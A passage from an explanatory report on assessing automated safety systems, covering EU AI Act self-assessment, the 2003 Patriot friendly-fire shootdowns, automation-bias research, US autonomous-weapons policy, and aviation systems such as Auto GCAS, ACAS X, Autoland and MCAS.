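For most Annex III systems, including those that evaluate emergency calls, the provider follows an "internal control" procedure that involves no outside body (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*). The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match the documentation (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). It then signs a declaration of conformity (which ISO and IEC would not call certification), applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

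According to the German testing organisation VDE, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand. A provider that retrains its model every month would therefore want to describe the retraining in its original assessment.

Software that detects cardiac arrest may also count as a medical device. The provider then follows the medical device procedure, which usually involves an outside body if the software informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act's duties for AI in such products start on 2 August 2028. Two call-screening products that do much the same thing could have to follow different procedures because their makers described the purpose differently.

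### Whether the recordings would have been enough

If these duties had been in force, a provider wanting to sell the Copenhagen software could probably have completed the self-assessment with only the study of recordings as evidence. It would have had the rates of false alarms and missed cases from more than 100,000 real calls in the city where the software would run. The software's screen let dispatchers ignore any alert, and they had a written protocol.

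A careful self-assessment might have exposed weaknesses in the system. The Act requires robustness as well as accuracy, and a load test could have shown that the servers were too small. The provider would also have needed evidence that the software worked for callers with accents or in noisy places. But it could have met the Act's requirements without showing that dispatchers did better with the alerts. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, but does not require it.

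This is defensible, because the Act exists mainly to prevent harm, and a tool that changes almost nothing does little harm. But a call centre might rely on a benefit it isn't getting. If it shortened its dispatchers' training because it expected the software to catch what they missed, it could recognise fewer cardiac arrests than before.

### The cases for and against self-assessment

An outside assessor would have read the same study of recordings and might well have approved the software too. Competent assessors are scarce, and the EU gave slow progress in setting up national assessment frameworks as one reason for the delay. A compulsory outside review would cost a small company money and take up its time, and could hold up an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

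Providers that assess their own systems are still accountable to national authorities, which can demand the documentation and order a system off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The customers are professional emergency services, which are much more able than ordinary consumers to test what they buy.

The provider chooses nearly everything that determines the assessment's result: the wording of the purpose, the metrics, the thresholds, and which groups of callers to examine separately. It also profits from a favourable result. Until there are standards for accuracy, the provider decides what "appropriate" means. Waymo judged its own June update good enough to return to freeways, and its cars drove into closed lanes again that autumn. Road workers and police could see those cars, but when call software misses a cardiac arrest, the family is unlikely to know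 that software was listening. An authority that relies on complaints will therefore learn of few such failures.

Outside review is probably most useful where the provider has the most discretion. An assessor could reject an intended purpose so narrow that it leaves dispatchers out of the assessment, or insist on error rates for callers who speak the language poorly. But an assessor would have caught the main problem in Copenhagen only if the rules had required testing dispatchers and software together. Changing what providers have to test may therefore matter more than changing who signs off on the assessment.

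A call centre doesn't have to wait for either change. Its purchase contract can require a silent run, followed by a period in which a computer randomly shows or hides the alerts, and let the centre cancel if recognition doesn't improve. The Commission has the power to extend outside assessment to other high-risk areas, for providers that don't apply harmonised standards or the EU's own specifications.

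## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and review within a minute

Unlike Copenhagen's dispatchers, who sometimes failed to act on a correct alert, US Army crews acted on wrong ones during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system twice accepted a report of an incoming missile that did not exist, and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. People could have stopped both launches, so the cases test the common claim that a human in the loop makes a system safe.

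Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them and displays them as symbols on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the 1970s designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly jets fly. Patriot used the same logic in crowded lower airspace, in effect outside the operational domain the logic was written for.

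### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait at the published height and speed. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the crew's screen showed the missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry.

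The battery sent a coded query to the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which should have answered automatically. There was no reply, and the crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

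The missing reply gave the crew little new information, because the computer already counted it as one sign of a missile. They needed information from elsewhere to catch the error, and they had very little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The British board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had this picture.

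Waiting would probably have helped too. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may be killed, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

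On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead, and the missile destroyed it.

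Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

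The two accounts disagree about whether anybody intended to fire. Hawley explains how the launch happened, but Central Command's summary doesn't explain why the operators were fooled. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he thought unwarranted, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if a senior commander rejected the recommendation.

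The extra safeguard failed in both accounts. In Hawley's version, the second look depended on a command that had a different effect than the officer expected, while in Central Command's version, three groups of people confirmed one another's mistake.

### What a test range could have revealed

The British inquiry and Hawley's account point to several causes, which need different tests.

| Cause | What happened in 2003 | A test that could expose it |
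|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria too broad | A descending jet matched criteria written to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Fly friendly jets towards a battery with their transponders off |
| Failed identification | The Tornado's transponder probably lost power without a cockpit warning, and the battery lacked one set of IFF codes | Check replies after take-off, and again with many radars sending queries at once |
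| Poor communication links | The battery could not see the wider air picture | Run an exercise with the equipment missing |
| Crews trained to trust the machine | Training covered generic threats but not how to identify false alarms | Send crews false missile tracks without warning |
| False radar tracks | Interference produced a missile that did not exist | Operate many batteries close together |

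A trial of one fully equipped battery firing at target missiles would probably reveal none of these faults. It might even make the broad criteria look like a strength, since they help the system catch every missile.

More realistic tests had already revealed several of them. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report that said Patriot had "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. In one exercise, a battery with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying together. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the US military confirmed mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), exercises in the region had identified too small a share of aircraft. Transponders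 became overloaded when too many radars queried them.

The Army deployed Patriot anyway. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that hitting targets took priority over avoiding friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, was "puzzled" that IFF's poor performance in exercises had never led to a thorough fix. A certifier with these results could have barred automatic mode wherever friendly aircraft were flying, or required protected return routes for them.

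Even rare errors mattered in Iraq because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been wrong.

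Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 flights without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below that, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Tests did show that Patriot was dangerous to friendly aircraft, but they could hardly have included enough flights to establish that it was safe enough.

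The campaign also provides the best argument for automatic operation. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Hawley agrees that such engagements are too fast and complicated for people to control each step.

### Automation bias in experiments

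Automation bias can lead people to miss something because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in 1999 in a simulated flight task. Some students had only their instruments, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

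Professionals trained for the task also make this mistake, though perhaps less often. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. This was no more frequent under time pressure, although a study of 28 people could easily have missed a modest effect. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors larger.

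Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to the Patriot crews'. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those who knew the most relied on AI less. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may be different for soldiers, but the result gives reason to doubt that a short introductory course is enough.

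Reviewers also find errors harder to spot when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a target, without machine advice. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If the pattern holds for reviewing a machine's alerts, reviewers of a more accurate system could miss a larger share of its errors, though there would be fewer to miss.

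None of these experiments shows how many more wrong launches a crew would stop with two minutes instead of one. Simultaneous alerts also cause a backlog, as they did for the drone's reviewer. If ten missiles appear together and each check takes 20 seconds, one operator can check only three within a minute. The crew would have to let the system fire at the other seven unchecked or let them through.

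### What a reviewer needs

Hawley says that "positive human control", an older Pentagon requirement, often meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about 2003: people were in the loop both times, but automation contributed to their not understanding how the system worked. How much protection they provide depends on how often they reject a wrong reading:

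**wrong launches = wrong classifications × share of them the crew accepts**

A crew that accepts 95% of wrong classifications prevents only 5% of the wrong launches that would happen without it. Time, practice, independent information and the authority to refuse all affect that share.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to read the screen, ask for information over a radio relay and decide. When time is that short, people can do part of the review beforehand. The Army briefing recommended "procedural" identification, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. The crew then needs only to check whether a track is inside a safe area or corridor. This works only if the planners coordinate with each other. The Tornado was following the published procedures, but they had been written without taking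 the batteries' positions into account.

Independent information matters because agreement between sources is weak evidence if they share a fault. Suppose each of two batteries mistakes a friendly jet for a missile once in 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, both will make the mistake with the same jet once in a million times. But if half of the errors have a shared cause, such as a flaw in their common software, both will make it about once in 2,000 times. On 2 April, the command centre had no obvious way to tell how strongly its second report confirmed the first.

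A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and a refusal has to take effect. A crew trained to engage early may feel that holding fire is riskier for both their careers and their lives. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. This was an effective safeguard against shooting down friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it "took Patriot out of the fight", because approval often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile. Even without this delay, a stop order can fail to reach everyone who can act, as the cancellation at Kenwood did.

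The last condition is practice with cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley criticises the training before 2003 as rote drills that taught crews to follow the procedure but not to question it. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that those who had seen an automated aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that crews changed jobs before becoming proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

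Hawley and the Defense Science Board differ on this point. The board's remedy was more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. His evidence is mostly experience, though the flight-task experiment supports his view. The board's remedy still seems better than leaving the software of 2003 to decide alone, but an assessor shouldn't assume it works without measuring the crews' performance.

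One way to test crews is to insert false missile tracks into ordinary shifts, with the launchers safely disconnected. If crews rejected all 30 false tracks in 30 independent trials, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they accept no more than about 10% of such tracks. The drills would also have to include realistic simulated attacks, because otherwise crews could pass by rejecting every track.

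In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. Navy investigators found that the ship's commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that the incident was entirely avoidable, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They attributed it to miscommunication and oversights, amid rushed training and failed equipment. The same weaknesses had contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

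### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such systems is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first version, from November 2012, aimed to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the directive named human error, communications degradation and failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of such failures. All three contributed to the 2003 shootdowns.

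According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the January 2023 version requires testing and evaluation and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. Testing must show that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than a human in the loop. That judgment can mean approving each shot or only deciding when and where to switch the system on.

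Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode may qualify. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave people little time to decide, but they also leave little time to correct a misreading.

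In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering a rewrite of the directive to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to finish the rewrite and must then review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much of the existing policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators have monitoring data and a way to intervene or stop the system, and that systems record how they select targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. With such a database, somebody might have compared the Patriot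 exercises of 1997, 2000 and 2002 before the war. The bill would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Supporters of the 2023 directive value it for requiring a review at all. *Autonomous weapon policy receives* credits it with setting responsible constraints and clarifying who is responsible for what. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them.

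Critics mostly object to how much the policy leaves open. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and the Senate bill doesn't describe that judgment either, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The vague phrase has the advantage of covering both a slow drone strike and a missile attack that lasts a minute. But an assessor can't test whether a system meets it without knowing how much time and information an operator must have, or how many of the machine's errors the operator must catch.

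Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon what protections its revised autonomous weapons policy would keep, including for AI that only recommends targets (Vincent, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm during development and testing.

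*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because a system's design largely determines how well people can oversee it. Hawley also complains that the Pentagon leaves most evaluation until a system is nearly finished, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign. But he says designers often have to find out by trial and error whether people can work with an automated system, which requires a prototype and experienced crews. A certificate issued before the contract could cover the prototype, but the Army would still need to test the finished system with the crews who will operate it.

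## Aircraft systems that act without waiting for the pilot

The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to catch their system's mistake, but an F-16 pilot who passes out in a dive may hit the ground within ten seconds. Since 2014, the US Air Force has let a computer take control of the jet when a crash is imminent, and the system has a good record. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, automatic action contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

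### How the F-16 predicts a crash

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to end the dive. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

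Auto GCAS uses a stored map of terrain heights and needs no extra sensors. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how it uses the map. The computer scans the terrain ahead, sorts the map points into bands by distance, and keeps the highest point in each band to form a side view of the worst terrain. It then predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery started now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity (5g), and a climb. The prediction accounts for the jet's weight, load and available thrust. The computer starts the recovery when the predicted path barely clears the terrain.

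The system only has to calculate whether the jet can still avoid hitting the ground, not whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

Skoog lists three design priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system may act only if it is reasonably certain that it won't make things worse, so it also checks its own data for faults. Preventing collisions comes last because the system can't prevent them if pilots switch it off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998) that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" earlier warning systems or turn them off because of false warnings.

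### Why it acts at the last possible moment

The height at which a recovery must start depends on whether the system waits for the pilot:

**starting height = descent rate × waiting time + height the recovery uses + safety margin**

Suppose a jet is descending at 200 metres a second and needs 700 metres to recover, plus a 50-metre safety margin. A system that acts alone can start the recovery at 750 metres. One that gives the pilot two seconds to respond loses another 400 metres, so it must sound its warning at 1,150 metres. It would give a false warning whenever a pilot in such a dive planned to pull out between those heights, and fighter pilots make steep dives routinely. Waiting for the pilot would therefore make the system less accurate as well as slower.

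In the Arizona dive, the jet lost more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, a two-second wait would have used up at least 1,800 of the remaining 3,000 feet.

Testers measure how late a recovery starts by its *available reaction time*, the number of seconds it could have been delayed and still cleared the ground. A long available reaction time means the system interrupted a pilot who didn't need help. In the tests Skoog describes, crews flew an F-16 toward a mountain. They left at least four seconds on the first runs, then three, two and 1.5 on later ones, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

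On other flights, testers checked for nuisance activations, first in set manoeuvres and then in freer flying. Wright-Patterson AFB reports that the testers flew very low to see whether the system would pull up when it shouldn't. On the last flight, a Lockheed engineer on board saw dirt rising from the desert floor but no unwarranted activation.

Air Combat Command reports that the test programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate for dives like those in the tests was below about 0.18%, with 95% confidence.

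The ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The maker's count doesn't include nuisance activations or crashes the system failed to prevent, but few jets that close to the ground with an unconscious pilot would have avoided a crash without it. Israel is now buying the system for its own F-16s, and the US Navy will install it on Super Hornets and Growlers (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, 2026).

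According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot can override the system, but the designers had to limit how easily the pilot could do so. An early test version allowed an override at any time. Skoog found that even a slight push on the stick in the wrong direction took the jet below the minimum safe height, according to an account from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. A disoriented pilot is quite likely to push the wrong way.

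### The same idea in a light aircraft

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a NASA system of this kind tuned for the Cessna 172, a small aircraft common at flying schools. It protected the aircraft in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed in very mountainous terrain.

The team then fed the system recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. In 34.05% of them, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once, mostly near airports. It reacted to practice emergency landings and touch-and-go landings, in which a pilot lands and takes off again without stopping.

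A student practising a landing may follow the same path for several seconds as a pilot about to hit the ground. The two pilots differ in what they intend, which a terrain map doesn't show. A light aircraft also has to start its recovery earlier than a fighter. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2g, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), so the recovery needs more room.

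These needless activations far outnumber the accidents the system could prevent. US general aviation, which is mostly private flying, had about 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the year LeClair and colleagues use as a baseline. Hook and colleagues estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of them. We would therefore expect about 0.008 preventable fatal accidents in the little over 3,000 hours of recorded flight. Needless activations would have occurred on about 2,700 of the flights, which is roughly 350,000 such flights for each preventable fatal accident. An assessor who saw only the 98.45% figure might have approved a system that most pilots would soon turn off.

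LeClair and colleagues flew another version of the NASA software 53 times and reported few nuisance activations. At a rate of 34%, about 18 of those flights would have had one, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. It may come from the software version, its tuning or the kind of flying.

Their proposed targets would allow the system to fail to avoid terrain up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The "do no harm" targets are stricter, allowing it to create a collision risk where none existed only once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours in cruise.

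### How ACAS X weighs alerts against collisions

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the rules.

The laboratory searched recordings from more than 100 US radars for occasions when aircraft came close to each other. It used these to build an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how the aircraft's speeds, turns and climb rates vary together and change over time. A computer can use the model to generate millions of new encounters, with different kinds in realistic proportions. Scenario catalogues for cars often lack such proportions.

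The designers then gave each bad outcome a cost: a very high one for a collision and a low one for an unnecessary alert. For each situation, the computer compares the available actions:

**cost of an action = immediate cost + average cost of what follows, assuming the best choice each time**

In an example with invented figures, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 5. Two aircraft are converging and will be closest in 30 seconds. Nine in ten such pairs turn away from each other within the next five seconds, and half of the rest do so in the five seconds after that. An alert delayed that long leaves a 15% chance of collision, so its expected penalty is 5 + 0.15 × 1,000 = 155.

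| Choice | 30 seconds before | 25 seconds before, still converging |
|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 5 + 0.1% × 1,000 = 6 | 5 + 2% × 1,000 = 25 |
| Wait five seconds | 10% × 25 = 2.5 | 50% × 155 = 77.5 |

The plan with the lowest total penalty is to wait and then to alert at 25 seconds if the aircraft are still converging. The computer solves the problem backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the penalties in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the penalties for the current heights, climb rates and time remaining. The delay comes from the penalty on alerts rather than from an explicit rule to act late.

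To validate the table, the developers simulated huge numbers of encounters with and without the system and compared the results. LeClair and colleagues recommend the same measure for ground collisions:

**risk ratio = (collisions not prevented + collisions caused) ÷ collisions without the system**

If 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a collision without the system, and with it 90 still do and 10 new collisions occur, the total falls to 100 and the risk ratio is 0.1. In simulation, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, had fewer collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. Standards bodies published its specification in 2018.

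Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) checked the logic mathematically. They proved, under stated assumptions, which advice is safe for a given geometry of two aircraft, and found cases where an early version of the table gave different advice. Random simulation could easily have missed these cases if they were rare.

ACAS Xa advises the pilots, who normally do the flying themselves, though some Airbus autopilots can follow such advice automatically. Airline pilots usually have enough time to respond. If an alert comes 25 seconds before the closest approach and the pilots respond in five, climbing at 1,500 feet a minute for the remaining 20 seconds gains about 500 feet. In the F-16, the computer has to do the flying because there isn't time to wait for the pilot.

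### What the encounter model assumes

The encounter model assumes that future traffic will resemble the traffic those radars recorded. Delivery drones that hover and turn sharply, or airliners approaching closely spaced runways, may behave differently. This is partly why the ACAS X family has separate versions for drones and for some special procedures. As with scenario catalogues for cars, running more simulations can't reveal a kind of encounter the model lacks.

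The simulations also need assumptions about pilots. For TCAS, the standard assumption is that pilots start to respond to a first alert within five seconds. In 2002, TCAS told one crew over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and another to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The same encounter could have counted as a success in a simulation where every pilot follows TCAS.

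### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop the aircraft without a pilot. A passenger can start it with a button. It can also start itself if it infers that the pilot is incapacitated. It can't measure consciousness directly, so it uses indirect evidence such as a loss of cabin pressure, or a pilot who doesn't respond after the autopilot has had to level the aircraft. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

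The FAA first approved Autoland in 2020, on a single-engine Piper. LeClair and colleagues describe such approvals as relaxing the usual redundancy requirement, because without intervention the emergency would probably end in a fatal crash. Suppose Autoland crashes in one landing out of 100. Nobody would accept that rate on routine flights, but it is far better than leaving the aircraft without a pilot. The argument depends on how often the system starts by mistake. Suppose it starts ten times with a healthy pilot for every real incapacitation. If nobody cancels, it causes 0.1 crashes for every 0.99 it prevents. If pilots cancel nine of the ten mistaken starts, it causes 0.01.

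The first reported emergency use of Garmin Autoland came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The plane landed safely near Denver. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025)).

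According to Aviation A2Z (2025), early reports suggested that the crew had been incapacitated, but the aircraft's operator said both pilots stayed conscious and capable throughout. Autoland automatically announces over the radio that the pilot is incapacitated, which may explain the confusion. If loss of pressure started the system, it acted on a wrong assessment of the crew's condition, but landing at a suitable airport was still a safe response. The pilots could also have cancelled the landing. One success shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but is little evidence of how often it will.

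### The seconds that Boeing allowed its pilots

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if it rose too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

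Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. That made such an activation look less than catastrophic, which helped to justify using a single sensor with the pilots, in effect, as its backup.

MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees a second up to 2.5 degrees. The movement a pilot had to correct therefore grew from about 1.1 degrees after four seconds to the full 2.5 after ten. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

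The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the accident pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. In its announcement, the NTSB noted that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew. HeraldNet reports that Boeing had checked its assumption in simulators, but with highly trained test pilots who faced a single alert and no underlying sensor failure. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also caused a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings.

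The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond (AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019)). Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never too strongly for pilots to counter by pulling back on the controls. The FAA also required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed a law directing the FAA to require realistic assumptions about pilots' response times in safety assessments.

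MCAS and Auto GCAS both act without the pilot's approval. An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS is usually harmless, but an unnecessary nose-down push by MCAS could crash the aircraft unless somebody stopped it. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that developers must examine whether a safety system could cause collisions in otherwise safe flight, as well as show that it prevents them.

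### How far learned systems can follow

The successful systems work in a narrow context, use good physical models, act late and have an override the pilot can use. So far, no learned system in civil aviation has a comparable record. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) write in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that artificial intelligence in cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still at the research and development stage.

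European rules are also at an early stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) described its approach as human-centred and risk-based, and listed a proposed third issue of its AI guidance paper. The second issue, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. It would probably not cover a learned system that took control from an unconscious pilot.

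A narrow context is the easiest feature to carry over. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the operational domain among the topics of the EASA proposal. A small domain makes a learned system easier to check. Researchers compressed the tables of the drone version of ACAS X into neural networks with a few numerical inputs, such as distance and speed. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) then proved mathematically that the networks met most of the safety properties they tested, and found a counterexample to one. This is much harder to do with the search drone's thermal pictures, which have many thousands of pixels and no written specification to check against.

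Good physical models are harder to carry over to learned systems. Engineers can calculate how an F-16 responds to a 5g pull, but a learned system takes its model from data. Stroeve and colleagues cite an analysis that found existing assurance standards poorly suited to such systems, partly because the standards lack methods for verifying datasets.

One solution is a runtime monitor that uses a physical model to check the learned component's commands and replaces them when they would become unsafe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies related methods to an experimental F-16. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the controller, which would suit software that is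 retrained monthly.

The monitor needs a definition of safety that it can compute. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already unsafe because it can't stop in time. A computer can calculate that from speed and distance, but it has no similar calculation for the search drone's labels. The guarantee also fails if the real machine behaves too differently from the model.

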